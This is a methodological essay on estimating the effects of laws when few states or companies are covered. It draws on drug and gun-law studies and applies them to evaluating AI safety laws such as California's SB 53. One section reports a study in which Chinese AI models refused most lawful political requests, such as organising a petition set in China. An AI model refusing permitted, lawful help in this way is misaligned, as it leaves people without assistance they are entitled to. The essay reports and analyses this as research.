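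Bachhuber's estimated reduction in deaths grew from 19.9% in the first year to 33.3% in the sixth, which had seemed to support a real effect. But only states that adopted early had a sixth year of data. *State policy heterogeneity analyses* (2026) warns that averages over a changing set of states can appear to show a growing effect when only the mix of states has changed.

Shover and colleagues think the association is spurious in both periods, partly because only about 2.5% of Americans use medical cannabis. That argument is weaker than it looks, since people at risk of an opioid overdose are also a small group and many of them have chronic pain. The reversal is better evidence that the association is spurious, because it would be odd for the same laws to prevent many deaths in one decade and cause many in the next.

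Later studies have not agreed on whether legalizing cannabis raises or lowers opioid deaths. Mathur and Ruhm (2022), in *Marijuana Legalization and Opioid Deaths*, extended the data to 2019, added controls for other drug laws and estimated which drugs were involved when a death certificate did not name them. They found more opioid deaths where medical cannabis was legal, especially where shops sold it. *Recreational and Medical Cannabis Legalization and Opioid Prescriptions and Mortality* applied a newer form of difference-in-differences to data from 2006 to 2020 and found no overall change. By then, according to Mathur and Ruhm, some states had approved medical cannabis as a treatment for opioid addiction, partly because of the 2014 result.

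### Oregon's Measure 110 and the arrival of fentanyl

On 1 February 2021 Oregon became the first state to decriminalise possession of small amounts of all illegal drugs. Under Measure 110, which voters had approved the previous November, possession carried a $100 fine instead of a criminal charge. Overdose deaths then rose by about 50% in a year.

Spencer (2022), in *Does decriminalization cause more drug overdose deaths?*, compared Oregon with a synthetic control matched to its monthly overdose death rate from 2018 to January 2021. Oregon had 977 overdose deaths from February to December 2021, 181 (23%) more than the 796 in the synthetic control. Spencer then repeated the analysis as if each of the other states had decriminalised drugs instead. The gap between a state and its synthetic control did not grow as much in any of them, relative to its earlier size. The result barely changed when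 he dropped individual states from the comparison, or when he treated November 2020 as the start of the policy in case people had reacted to the vote.

Joshi and colleagues (2023) also used a synthetic control, with data to March 2022, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre that publicised the study. They reported no significant effect, but their estimate was positive, at 0.268 extra deaths per 100,000 people a month. That is about 11 deaths a month in a state of 4.2 million people, compared with about 16 in Spencer's study. The two studies differed more on whether chance could explain the increase than on its size.

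Neither study fully accounted for fentanyl, a synthetic opioid far stronger than heroin that spread through the American drug supply from east to west. *Drug Decriminalization, Fentanyl, and Fatal Overdoses in Oregon* (Zoorob, Park and colleagues, 2024) dated fentanyl's arrival in each state by the share of drug samples seized by police that contained it. That share rose most sharply in late 2014 in parts of New England, but not until the first half of 2021 in Oregon, just as Measure 110 took effect.

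A regression can include this kind of hazard as an extra term:

Y_it = α_i + φ_t + β × D_it + θ × F_it + ε_it

F_it is fentanyl's share of the drug samples in state i in period t, and θ is the number of deaths that each percentage point adds. The year effect φ_t does not solve the problem, because it removes only what changes equally everywhere. If a researcher leaves F out, a simple difference-in-differences gives

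Estimate = β + θ × (rise in F in the treated state − rise in F in the comparison states)

Zoorob and colleagues estimate that each percentage-point rise in fentanyl's share adds 0.16 deaths per 100,000 people per half-year (θ). Suppose the share rises by 20 points in Oregon and by 5 points in the comparison states, where most of the increase came years earlier. Even if decriminalisation had no effect, its estimated effect would be 0.16 × (20 − 5) = 2.4 extra deaths per 100,000 people per half-year.

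Zoorob's team estimated Measure 110's effect with and without accounting for fentanyl, using patterns in other states to estimate what would have happened in Oregon without the measure. Without fentanyl in the model, Measure 110 was associated with 1.83 extra deaths per 100,000 per half-year. Adding fentanyl changed the estimate to −0.51, with an interval from −1.70 to 0.69. Over two years, that interval runs from 289 fewer deaths to 117 more, which excludes Spencer's estimate of 181 extra deaths in eleven months. When the team added fentanyl to Spencer's regression, his estimate fell from 0.25 extra deaths per 100,000 per month to 0.09. The new interval reached 0.31, so this test did not rule out his original estimate.

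Spencer's checks could not have separated the effect of decriminalisation from that of fentanyl's arrival. His synthetic control closely matched Oregon before 2021 partly because fentanyl had not yet taken over Oregon's drug market. He also tested other states as if they had decriminalised drugs, and found that Oregon was unusual in 2021, but the late arrival of fentanyl would have made it unusual too.

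The same error can make a useless law look effective, as happened with right-to-carry laws during the crack epidemic. It may also have happened with cannabis laws before 2010, when the opioid epidemic was growing more slowly in the West.

### When the law changes the control variable

Adjusting for fentanyl is right only if decriminalisation did not affect the fentanyl measure. Hall, Hansen and Matsuzawa (2026) argue in *Did Drug Decriminalization Increase Overdoses* that it may have. Drug arrests fell sharply, so police sent fewer samples of other drugs to the laboratories. Fentanyl's share of the samples could therefore rise even if there was no more fentanyl on the streets.

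Suppose police submit 1,000 samples, of which 200 contain fentanyl. After decriminalisation, they still submit 200 samples with fentanyl but only 400 without it, so the share containing fentanyl rises from 20% to 33%. At 0.16 deaths per 100,000 for each percentage point, the regression would attribute about 2.1 deaths per 100,000 to an increase in fentanyl that did not happen, and subtract them from the estimated effect of the law. That is more than the entire unadjusted estimate of 1.83.

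Hall and colleagues still find that decriminalisation increased overdoses when they use other measures of fentanyl. They estimate 1,186 excess deaths from 2021 to 2023 in Oregon and 1,895 in Washington, where a court ruling struck down the drug possession law in February 2021. Zoorob's team had considered whether decriminalisation drew fentanyl into Oregon, and noted that all four neighbouring states saw a surge at about the same time. This is good evidence that fentanyl would have come anyway, but it does not show that the share of police samples containing fentanyl was an accurate measure of its spread.

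The evidence therefore supports neither Spencer's original figure nor a confident finding of no effect. Oregon's legislature voted to make possession a crime again in March 2024, six months before Zoorob's study appeared.

### Laws that arrive together

Measure 110 also combined decriminalisation with money for addiction treatment, but the state paid out most of that money only after August 2022. The early studies therefore measured decriminalisation without the treatment meant to accompany it. Portugal's 2001 decriminalisation was one of 13 strategies in a national plan, so, as Spencer notes, a fall in deaths there could reflect the whole plan.

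When two laws start on the same day in the same places, no regression can separate them. The variables D₁ and D₂, which mark where each law applies, are then identical:

β₁ × D₁ + β₂ × D₂ = (β₁ + β₂) × D₁

The data show only the combined effect of the two laws. To separate their effects, a researcher needs places that have one law without the other, or enough time between the introduction of the two.

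In *Methodological considerations for estimating policy effects in the context of co-occurring policies*, Griffin, Schuler and colleagues (2021) measured how much this matters. They repeated the fictitious-law test on opioid deaths, but gave two policies to each of 5 or 30 states. They varied the time between the policies and the size of both effects, then estimated the first policy's effect with and without the second policy in the model.

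| Gap between the policies | Average error if the model omits the second policy: autoregressive | Same error: two-way fixed effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 years | 82% | 90% |
| 3–4 years | about −7% | 45% |

With an error of 82%, a policy that cuts deaths by 10% appears to cut them by about 18%. Because the autoregressive model works from year-to-year changes, it depends less on what happens several years later, so a longer gap helps it more.

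Including both policies in the autoregressive model cut its average error to below 2%, even when the policies were a year or less apart. But the estimates were less precise when the policies were that close together, so a study could easily miss a policy that worked. The researchers recommend a gap of at least three to four years for the autoregressive model and six to seven for two-way fixed effects. Adding states that had only one of the two policies also improved the estimates.

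Other conditions made the effects harder to estimate even when the model included both policies. If the same policy always came first, the autoregressive model overstated its effect by 11% to 23% and understated the effect of the second by 6% to 24%. If effects took three years to build up, the variance was eight times larger for policies introduced within a year of each other, and twice as large for policies introduced further apart. Of 145 opioid policy studies published between 2005 and 2018, 94 controlled for no other policy.

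A fixed order also changes what an estimate means. Mathur and Ruhm discuss a study by Chan, Burkhardt and Flyr that associated recreational cannabis shops with 21% fewer opioid deaths. Shops open only where recreational use is already legal, so the figure compares states with shops to states that had legalised without them. Legalisation itself had a coefficient of 0.19 and shops one of −0.23. Compared with a state that had neither, the reduction was only 4%:

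e^(0.19 − 0.23) − 1 = −0.04

Illinois's audits will raise the same issue. The large developers that must hire auditors are already subject to SB 53, so an evaluation can estimate what audits add to disclosure but not what they would achieve alone.

Griswold and colleagues found that no method was best in every case. Synthetic control methods had less bias when a policy's effect faded, but their estimates varied more. Autoregressive methods gave less variable estimates but understated the uncertainty. Difference-in-differences methods performed poorly when effects rose and then fell. Evaluators who expect companies to comply carefully at first and then lose interest should include a synthetic control among their methods and accept more uncertain estimates.

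### What else changed around the AI laws

An evaluator of SB 53 would have to separate it from most of the following:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | The European Commission publishes its code of practice for general-purpose AI |
| 2 August 2025 | The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| 29 September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 |
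| November 2025 | Google releases Gemini 3, and Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.5 |
| December 2025 | President Trump orders a task force to challenge state AI laws in court; New York's governor signs the RAISE Act |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 |
| 12 June – 1 July 2026 | After a federal order, Anthropic switches off both models; Fable 5 returns on 1 July |
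| 6 July 2026 | Illinois enacts its frontier AI law |
| July 2026 | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face attack, and other developers begin searching for similar incidents |
| August 2026 | Start date set by the AI Act for the Commission's power to fine model developers |
| 18 November 2026 | California proposes mandatory safety standards |

The European duties began five months before SB 53 took effect, a gap well inside the range where Griffin and colleagues found the largest errors. They also apply to many of the same companies. Comparing Meta, which refused to sign the EU code, with companies that signed would prove little, because the Act's duties still apply to Meta and it is only one company.

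Some of these changes push the outcome in opposite directions. A company pause, such as Anthropic's withdrawal of its two models in June, reduces the incidents those models can cause whether or not SB 53 works, while a more capable generation of models may increase incidents. Comparing the first half of 2026 with the second would measure the net effect of SB 53 and the other changes.

Like fentanyl, new models do not change the danger equally for everyone. The developers that SB 53 covers are likely to be the first whose systems gain dangerous abilities, so the hazard will probably grow faster among them than among smaller developers. Comparing the two groups could then make the law look harmful even if it prevented many incidents.

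### Changes made before the legal date

The evaluator also has to decide when the "before" period ends. States typically let doctors use a prescription database voluntarily at first and require them to check it only months or years later. If some doctors start checking early, opioid prescribing falls before the mandate.

Suppose dispensing would have stayed at 100 without any policy. Voluntary use reduces it to 90 before the mandate, and the mandate then reduces it to 80. An evaluator who treats 90 as the normal level will find an effect of −10, but the programme's total effect is −20. A synthetic control can produce the same error, because it is built to match a path that voluntary use has already lowered.

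Aggarwal, Coull and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the effects of policy interventions subject to early adoption*, split the total into two parts:

Total effect = effect of early adoption + additional effect of the mandate

The method first estimates the effect of early adoption from the years before the mandate, using states without any programme for comparison. It then subtracts that estimate from the outcomes and applies a synthetic control to what remains. This reduced the bias in simulations. In real data from 2000 to 2016, the estimates pointed to less opioid dispensing after both stages, but they were too imprecise to be statistically significant.

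The split assumes that the effect of early adoption would have stayed at its last value before the mandate, which fits AI badly. If voluntary use would have kept growing anyway, the method attributes the later growth to the mandate.

AI companies began publishing safety frameworks before any law required them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023 and OpenAI in December 2023. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, when 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own. The bill that became SB 53 was not introduced until January 2025. A comparison that starts on 1 January 2026 will therefore show little change in whether the leading companies have a framework.

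Early action counts as an effect of a law only if companies acted because they expected the law. Suppose companies fully tested 40% of their new models for biological-weapons risk in 2023, 70% in 2025 and 80% in 2026, after the law took effect. Comparing 2025 with 2026 gives an effect of 10 percentage points. If the law caused that whole increase, and companies made half of the earlier 30-point increase because they expected the law, the total effect is 25 points. If testing would have reached 80% in 2026 even with no law passed or expected, the effect is zero.

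Measuring from an earlier date can credit a law with changes that had other causes. If researchers measure SB 53's effects from September 2025, they will include changes that companies made for the EU in August. If they measure from the Seoul promises, they will include the effects of public pressure, customers' demands and California's earlier bill, SB 1047. The veto of that bill in September 2024 is a partial test. If companies had been acting mainly because they expected it to pass, some should have slowed their safety work after the veto. If they carried on, they probably had stronger motives, though one of these may have been the EU's upcoming rules.

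Anticipation can also make a law look better than it is. A developer might rush to release a risky model before the deadline, which would raise incidents in the "before" period and lower them afterwards. A company might instead delay spending on compliance if it hopes a court will strike the law down, as some may have done with SB 53 after the federal government announced a task force to challenge state AI laws.

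Researchers often handle anticipation by dropping the months in which people might have reacted early. For AI, dropping everything since SB 1047's introduction in February 2024 would leave 2023 as the baseline, when models could do far less. An earlier baseline reduces the error from anticipation but increases the error from a changing hazard. Evaluators should show how much the answer changes with the starting date.

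### Checks and adjustments for AI rules

A comparison outcome that the law does not affect can reveal that something else was changing, but only if it responds to the same outside changes as the main outcome. Bachhuber's team checked deaths from heart disease and septicaemia. A late opioid epidemic would not have affected either, so the check could not have caught the most likely error.

For SB 53, one candidate is ordinary mistakes by AI agents, such as deleting a user's files. These probably depend on how capable and reliable the models are, but the law concerns catastrophic risk. Suppose serious security incidents per million tasks fall by 30% after the law, while ordinary mistakes fall by 25%. If general improvements in reliability affect both equally, the law's share is

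1 − 0.70 / 0.75 = 0.07

or a 7% reduction. This would understate the law's effect if the testing it prompted also prevented ordinary mistakes.

Researchers can also adjust for capability directly, by giving every model the same tests and comparing incident rates among models with similar scores. They should run the tests themselves, because relying on published results could create the same problem as the police samples in Oregon. A disclosure law might lead companies to publish strong scores they would otherwise have kept private, which would raise measured capability even if real capability hadn't changed. Researchers would then expect too many incidents and credit the law with preventing some that were never going to happen.

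Comparing models with equal capability scores can hide part of a rule's effect, even if the scores are perfect. Suppose a company has one incident a year for every two points its best released model scores. Without a rule, it would release a model that scores 60 and have 30 incidents. Because of the rule, it holds that model back and releases one that scores 50, which would cause 25 incidents. It also adds safeguards that prevent 5 of those. The rule has reduced incidents from 30 to 20, but an evaluator who compares models with equal scores will find a reduction of only 5, because the comparison leaves out the 5 incidents avoided by holding back the stronger model.

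The adjusted figure shows only whether the rule made models of a given capability safer. Evaluators should report it next to the unadjusted figure and explain how the rule might have changed capability. They could also adjust for something the rule is unlikely to have changed, such as a company's scores before anyone proposed the rule, though those scores become a poor guide within a year or two.

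Adjusting for capability also requires some similarly capable models from before and after the law. If every model released after the law is more capable than every model released before it, the regression has to extrapolate how the older safeguards would have performed on newer models. Comparing regulated and unregulated developers in the same months avoids that extrapolation, but only if some unregulated developer has a model as capable as those the law covers.

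## Drawing conclusions when only a few developers or places are regulated

SB 53 applies to a handful of companies, New York City's hiring law applies to one city, and Measure 110 applied to one state. When a rule covers so few companies or places, its effect is hard to distinguish from chance. Incidents at a company may fall because a law worked or because the company had a lucky year, and there may be no similar company under the same law to help estimate how much luck matters.

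### Why ordinary standard errors fail

In the simplest comparison, a researcher subtracts the average outcome of N₀ untreated units from the average outcome of N₁ treated ones. The variance of this estimate is

Variance = σ₁² / N₁ + σ₀² / N₀

Here σ₁ and σ₀ measure how much treated and untreated units vary for reasons other than the law. The usual formulas estimate σ₁ from the differences among treated units. With only one treated unit, there are no differences to measure, so the formulas set σ₁ to zero. Suppose there is one treated unit and 100 untreated ones, and σ₁ and σ₀ are both 1. The true variance of the estimated effect is 1.01 (1/1 + 1/100), but the formulas would give about 0.01, making the standard error about a tenth of the correct size.

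Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated a treatment that does nothing, with 100 untreated units. They used a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time:

| Treated units | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 4 | 16% |
| 5 | 15% |

The simulated data were unusually well behaved, so real studies could do worse. The problem comes from the number of treated units, not their share, so a law that covers 50 companies out of 10,000 is easier to evaluate than one that covers 1 out of 10. Clustered standard errors have the same flaw when only one state or company is treated, and Alvarez and colleagues advise against reporting them in that case.

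Collecting more data from the same company helps very little. Suppose a company's results shift by chance in a way that affects all its tests, with a standard deviation of a, and each test adds independent noise with a standard deviation of b. The standard error of an average over n tests is

√(a² + b² / n)

If a is 5 percentage points and b is 30, the standard error is 5.8 points with 100 tests and 5.0 with 10,000, and adding more tests cannot bring it below 5.

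### Using other units to measure chance

Conley and Taber's 2011 solution is to use the untreated units to estimate how much a unit changes by chance. The researcher calculates each unit's before-and-after change, subtracts the average change of the untreated units, and checks how unusual the treated unit's result is compared with the untreated units' results. Suppose a state passes a law and its gun homicide rate falls by 1.2 more than the average change in 40 states without the law. If the changes in 3 of those 40 states differed from that average by at least 1.2 in either direction, the p-value is 3/40, or 0.075.

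This method works even if each state's figures are closely related from year to year, because it uses only one change per state. But it assumes that the treated state varies as much as the others and that the law doesn't make the outcome more variable. Small states break the first assumption because their death rates vary more, so the method gives too many false positives when the treated state is small. Ferman and Pinto (2019) correct for this by estimating how variability depends on population and rescaling the results, which requires many untreated states.

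Alvarez and colleagues recommend a slightly modified version of Conley and Taber's method that is exactly a permutation test. The researcher pretends that the law applied to every other possible set of units and counts how often the "effect" is at least as large as the real one. Because the real assignment is always counted, the p-value can't be lower than one divided by the number of possible assignments. With one treated company among eight, the p-value is 1/8 even if that company shows the largest change. With three treated companies among seven, there are 35 possible assignments, so the p-value can fall to 1/35.

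| Treated units | All units | Possible assignments | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 7 | 21 | 0.048 |
| 3 | 7 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 4 | 8 | 70 | 0.014 |

A researcher can also assess whether a result could be due to chance by comparing the treated unit's result after the law with its own variation before it. This method does not assume that different companies are equally variable, but it requires a long and stable record from before the law. With quarterly data from the start of 2023, an evaluator of SB 53 would have 12 quarters before the law, so the p-value for the first quarter after it could not be below 1/13, or 0.077. AI companies have also changed so much since 2023 that their early quarters are a poor guide to how much their results vary now.

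If a law covers several companies or places, researchers can use the separate estimates for each one to test whether the law had an effect. Suppose the law does nothing, and each company's estimate is equally likely to be positive or negative. The chance that six independent estimates all have the same sign is 2/2⁶, or 0.031. With five companies it is 0.063. Sign-change tests, which use this idea, therefore need at least six treated companies to reach the conventional 5% level. They also assume that the law has the same expected effect on every company. In the method of Hagemann (2023), the researcher instead sets a limit on how much more variable the treated unit could be than the others. The researcher can then report how high that limit would have to be before the result stopped being significant.

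| Approach | Where the information about chance comes from | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Conley and Taber | Untreated units | Treated and untreated units are equally variable |
| Ferman and Pinto | Untreated units, adjusted for size | Size, or another recorded trait, explains any difference in variability |
| Comparison with the unit's own past | Earlier periods | The unit was as variable before the law as after it |
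| Sign-change tests | The treated units | Errors are independent and equally likely in either direction |
| Hagemann | Untreated units, with many observations in each | The researcher's limit on the treated unit's variability is high enough |

Alvarez and colleagues suggest reporting the p-value from every method whose assumptions are believable in that case. If at least one of those methods is valid, relying on the largest p-value controls the false positive rate but makes a real effect easier to miss.

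### Synthetic control

All these methods need a good estimate of what would have happened without the law. If only one state is treated, the average of all the other states may be a poor comparison. Synthetic control, as in the studies of right-to-carry laws and Measure 110, uses a weighted average instead:

Synthetic outcome in year t = w₁ × Y₁t + w₂ × Y₂t + … + w_J × Y_Jt

The weights w cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Researchers choose the weights that minimize the squared differences between the treated state and the weighted average in the years before the law. They usually match on other characteristics too, such as poverty and population density. They leave out states that adopted a similar law in the same period.

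Here is an example with two untreated states, using gun homicides per 100,000 people:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | After the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| State B | 8.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Synthetic control (75% A, 25% B) | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.75 | 5.0 |
| Treated state | 5.1 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 4.0 |

Before the law, the treated state was never more than 0.1 away from its synthetic control, and the typical gap (the square root of the average squared gap) was 0.09. After the law, the gap was −1.0, an estimated fall of 20%. That gap is more than eleven times the typical gap before the law. To test whether this ratio is unusual, researchers compare it with the ratios for untreated states, as Spencer did for Oregon. This is a permutation test, so its p-value has the same floor.

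The floor on the p-value matters in practice because many of the best-known applications of synthetic control have only a few comparison units, as *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2024) points out. *Association of Changes in Missouri Firearm Laws* had 13 comparison states for evaluating Missouri's repeal of its handgun permit law. With 14 states including Missouri, the permutation test could not have given a p-value below 1/14, or 0.071, however sharply suicides rose after the repeal.

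A close match before the law can also happen by chance. If a researcher has 39 states to weight and only a dozen years to match, some combination will probably fit well even if those states have little in common with the treated one. The gap between the treated state and its match then tends to widen after the law, whether or not the law had any effect. Repeating the exercise for untreated states partly corrects for this, because their matches also look better than they are. A poor match is easier to spot, as in Missouri, where suicide rates among young adults were above those of the synthetic control from 1999 to 2002, years before the repeal.

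### Connecticut's handgun permit law

In October 1995 Connecticut began requiring a permit to buy a handgun. Rudolph, Stuart and colleagues (2015), in *Association between Connecticut's permit-to-purchase handgun law and homicides*, built a synthetic control from 39 states without such a law. The synthetic control predicted 740 gun murders in Connecticut over the next ten years, and there were 444, or 40% fewer, as the television station WTVR (2015) reported. The real and synthetic states had matched closely before 1996, and they continued to match on homicides committed without guns, according to The Independent. That counts against explanations that would have reduced all murders, such as a stronger economy.

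Daniel Webster, who led the research, told reporters that 40% was "probably a little higher than I would have guessed". The statistician Andrew Gelman also thought the estimate was too high. In his blog post *michael lacour in 20 years* (2015), he took seriously the objection that Connecticut has close ties to New York City, where crime fell sharply in the same years.

NSSF's *Weak Bloomberg Study Draws Unfounded Conclusions* (2015), from the gun industry's trade association, accused the researchers of choosing years and states to suit their conclusion. It objected that the comparison used Nevada, California and Rhode Island but not Massachusetts, New York or New Jersey. The researchers had good reason to leave out the last three, which already had permit laws. But those are also the neighbours most likely to share Connecticut's regional trends. Comparing Connecticut with them would have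 been a useful extra check, since their laws were old and any effect had probably stopped changing.

Rhode Island received most of the weight in synthetic Connecticut, so the result depended heavily on one small state. Rhode Island has about a million people, so ten more gun homicides a year would raise its rate by about 1 per 100,000. If its weight was 70%, the synthetic rate would rise by 0.7. In Connecticut, with 3.4 million people, 0.7 per 100,000 is about 24 deaths a year. The study's estimate was about 30 lives saved a year, so a lasting rise of ten gun homicides a year in Rhode Island, from local causes, could account for most of the apparent effect.

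The original study used data from 1984 to 2005. When McCourt and colleagues used data from 1985 to 2017, the estimated reduction in gun homicides fell to 28%, according to Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*. The estimated reduction in gun suicides rose, from 15% in a study of 1981 to 2012 to 33% in the study by McCourt's team. All these estimates point to fewer deaths, but their size varies greatly with the period and the model.

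Both periods also include a second law. In 1999 Connecticut became the first state to let police seize guns from people they considered dangerous, and two synthetic control studies associated that law with fewer gun deaths. A synthetic control matched to the years before 1995 cannot separate the effects of the two laws, so part of the reduction that researchers credit to the permit law may be due to the seizure law.

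### What a single state can show

RAND's Schell and colleagues advise researchers and reviewers to treat studies with one treated state as exploratory, with "unknown generalizability or statistical significance". They particularly doubt the permutation tests used in these studies. Such a test is valid if every state was equally likely to get the law, or if outcomes in all of them would have varied to the same degree without it. Most gun studies are unlikely to meet either condition unless they use only states that resemble the treated one. But removing states raises the smallest p-value the test can produce. For a study of Connecticut, that minimum is 1/40, or 0.025, with 39 comparison states, and 1/8, or 0.125, with only the seven most similar states.

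Avoiding conventional significance tests does not give synthetic control much of an advantage when data are sparse. Degli Esposti and colleagues, who reviewed 17 synthetic control studies of gun laws, are more optimistic. They argue that the method can be used where data are too sparse for others because it does not rely on these tests. But 16 of the 17 studies used permutation tests, which also have trouble with small numbers, and a study that does no testing still has to show that its result is not due to chance.

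Missouri's repeal of its permit law in 2007 strengthens the case that such laws reduce gun deaths. McCourt's team estimated that gun homicides rose by 47% after the repeal. If deaths fall in one state after it adopts a law and rise in another after it repeals one, coincidence is a less likely explanation, because unrelated local events would have had to push deaths in the expected direction both times. Degli Esposti and colleagues call the evidence for permit laws "compelling", although all four synthetic control studies of those laws concerned Connecticut, Missouri or both. A 2025 study, *Examining the impacts of firearm purchaser licensing laws on firearm deaths*, added Maryland, which adopted such a law, and Michigan, which repealed one.

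Single-state studies can also reveal differences in compliance that a pooled estimate would hide. After several states extended background checks to private gun sales, the number of checks rose in Delaware and Oregon but not in Washington or Colorado. Protesters in Washington held an "I will not comply" rally, and many officials in Colorado said they would not enforce the law.

Such studies are still needed when data from more states are combined. *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates*, which compared many states, found that permit laws were associated with fewer gun homicides. It notes that homicide may already have been falling in the states that adopted them, and recommends checking the result with other methods, including synthetic control. In *Statistical methods to estimate the impact of gun policy on gun violence*, Ben-Michael, Doucette and colleagues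 (2024) list several kinds of study that found reductions after permit laws. Together with the reversal in Missouri, these findings make it likely that the laws save lives, but they don't make 40% or 28% a reliable forecast for the next state.

### Eight AI models

Comparisons of AI models can be just as fragile. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether Chinese models are especially unwilling to help with political requests. Four American and four Chinese models were given 58 harmful political requests and 58 harmful non-political requests of similar severity. The comparison effectively used one number per model, its refusal rate for political requests minus its refusal rate for non-political ones. On average, this difference was 18.4 percentage points higher for the Chinese models.

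There are 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four. In 17 of them, the gap between the groups was at least as large as the one observed, so the p-value was 17/70, or 0.243. Also counting gaps at least this large in the opposite direction would double the p-value. The estimate used 928 answers, but having only eight models still limited the test.

The apparent gap between the two countries also depended on which models were included. It was 16.8 points without OpenAI's GPT-4o, and −0.9 points without both GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. These figures imply that removing Gemini alone, one of the eight models, would have reduced the gap to about 7 points, less than half its original size.

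Liu and colleagues got a much clearer result by changing the request instead of the model. They asked each model for help with lawful political activities, such as organising a petition, and changed only the place names and the word for the government. The Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China and 24% of those set in a foreign democracy. A model's general caution cannot explain the difference, because each model is compared with itself.

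This is strong evidence about those four models but weaker evidence about Chinese models in general, because a sign-change test on four models cannot give a p-value below 2/2⁴, or 0.125. It also does not show that Chinese regulation caused the refusals. The American models also refused 23% of requests about China and none about the foreign democracy, and Liu and colleagues do not claim to have identified an effect of regulation.

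### Which companies SB 53 covers

An evaluation of SB 53 has to begin with a list of the companies it covers, and that list is uncertain. A Brookings article counts five to eight covered companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but also states that no current model reaches 10^26 FLOP. If that were true, the law would cover only companies that had started training such a model. In November 2026, the Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still listed which companies to cover among the choices California has to make in implementing the law.

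The number of regulated companies also depends on the duty, because the revenue threshold applies to safety frameworks but not to transparency reports. An evaluator should settle the list of companies for each duty before looking at outcomes, since adding or dropping one could change the result as much as dropping Gemini did. The New York and Illinois laws will add few companies to the treated group because they use the same thresholds.

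The next three sections propose ways to evaluate the law with so few companies, all of which came under it on the same day.

### Comparing covered and uncovered developers

The most familiar design would compare the covered companies with developers below the thresholds, before and after January 2026. With six covered companies and ten others, there are 8,008 ways to choose the six, so the smallest possible p-value in a permutation test would be 1/8,008, which is low enough not to be an obstacle.

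The law did not choose the six developers it covers at random, and the danger probably grows faster at the largest developers with or without the law. A permutation test could therefore give a p-value of 1/8,008 even if the law had no effect, because the result would reflect only the difference between large and small developers. Comparing a covered company's users in California with its users elsewhere would not help either, because companies probably follow the same safety practices worldwide.

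Synthetic control may also be unable to match a covered company, because a weighted average of uncovered companies can't be higher than the highest of them. If a covered company has 12 incidents a quarter and no uncovered company has more than 4, no set of weights can produce 12. Using incidents per million tasks may reduce the difference in scale, but the uncovered companies' models would still be less capable.

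*Imperfect Synthetic Controls* (January 2026) offers a partial solution. A treated unit may be too extreme for any mix of other units to match, but it can still be part of a mix that matches another unit. Suppose that before the law, a medium-sized developer had 8 incidents a quarter, the average of a covered company's 12 and a small developer's 4. After the law, the medium-sized and small developers stay at 8 and 4, but the average of the covered company and the small developer drops to 6. The covered company makes up half of that average, so its incidents must have fallen by 4.

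The paper applied this approach to Wisconsin's handgun waiting period. Wisconsin's own synthetic control supplied only about 10% of the final estimate, and most of the rest came from Iowa, Indiana and Mississippi. For SB 53, the approach would require a few developers that the law doesn't cover and that resemble a mixture of large and small ones. It would not correct for a new generation of models that changed the risks only at the largest companies.

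### Comparing practices within a company

A researcher could compare practices that SB 53 requires with similar ones it does not, which avoids having to compare different companies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index would be a good starting point because it scored the major developers just before the law took effect. The researcher could divide its indicators into items the law requires companies to publish and items it does not, such as energy use, and score both groups again under the same rules.

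Suppose a company disclosed 60% of the required items in 2025 and 75% in 2026, while its disclosure of the other items rose from 50% to 58%. The estimated effect is

(75 − 60) − (58 − 50) = 7 percentage points

Anything that made the company more open in general would raise both figures, so its effect would cancel out. Liu and colleagues gained the same advantage by comparing each model with itself, but they could keep their requests almost identical, and no two company practices are that similar.

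The law may also affect disclosure of items it does not mention. If staff stopped working on energy reports to prepare the required documents, the comparison would overstate the law's benefit. For example, if disclosure of the other items would have reached 62% without the law, the required items would have risen by 12 points anyway, and the law's effect on them would be 3 points instead of 7. If the law made a company more open about everything, the comparison would understate the effect.

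Each company supplies one estimate, however many items the index contains. If the estimates for six companies are all positive, a sign-change test gives a p-value of 0.031. With five companies the lowest possible p-value is 0.063, so whether the study can reach significance at the 0.05 level depends on how many companies are on the list, which is uncertain. The test also assumes that the companies' errors are independent, which would not hold if developers copy one another's reports.

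Something other than California's law, such as the EU's rules on many of the same dangers, may have led every company to favour the required items. Brookings notes that California makes companies publish their safety frameworks, while the EU lets them submit the information privately to regulators. The researcher should therefore give most weight to what companies publish, since more thorough testing would be harder to attribute to either government.

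### Documents and testimony

An evaluator can also investigate how a company made a particular decision, which political scientists call process tracing. The evaluator sets out the steps by which the law could have changed the decision, does the same for each rival explanation, and looks for evidence that would be likely under one explanation and unlikely under the others. This method does not need a comparison group, so it can work with a single company.

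For example, a developer might delay a model by three weeks to finish a biological-weapons assessment. If SB 53 caused the delay, staff messages from before the decision should discuss the law's requirements. If a technical fault caused it, engineers' records should show the fault. If the company had planned the same three-week delay before legislators introduced the bill, the law probably did not cause it.

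The value of a document depends on how much more likely it is under one explanation than under another:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the law was the cause / chance of the evidence if it was not)

Suppose the researcher begins with even odds that the law caused the delay. She then finds an internal memo that postpones the release because the assessment required by SB 53 is incomplete. She thinks there was a 40% chance that such a memo would exist if the law caused the delay, and a 5% chance if it did not. The memo therefore raises the odds to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. A press release in which the company says it tested the model "in line with SB 53" would be very weak evidence, because a company would say this whatever its reasons for testing. If the corresponding chances are 90% and 80%, the press release raises the probability only from 50% to 53%.

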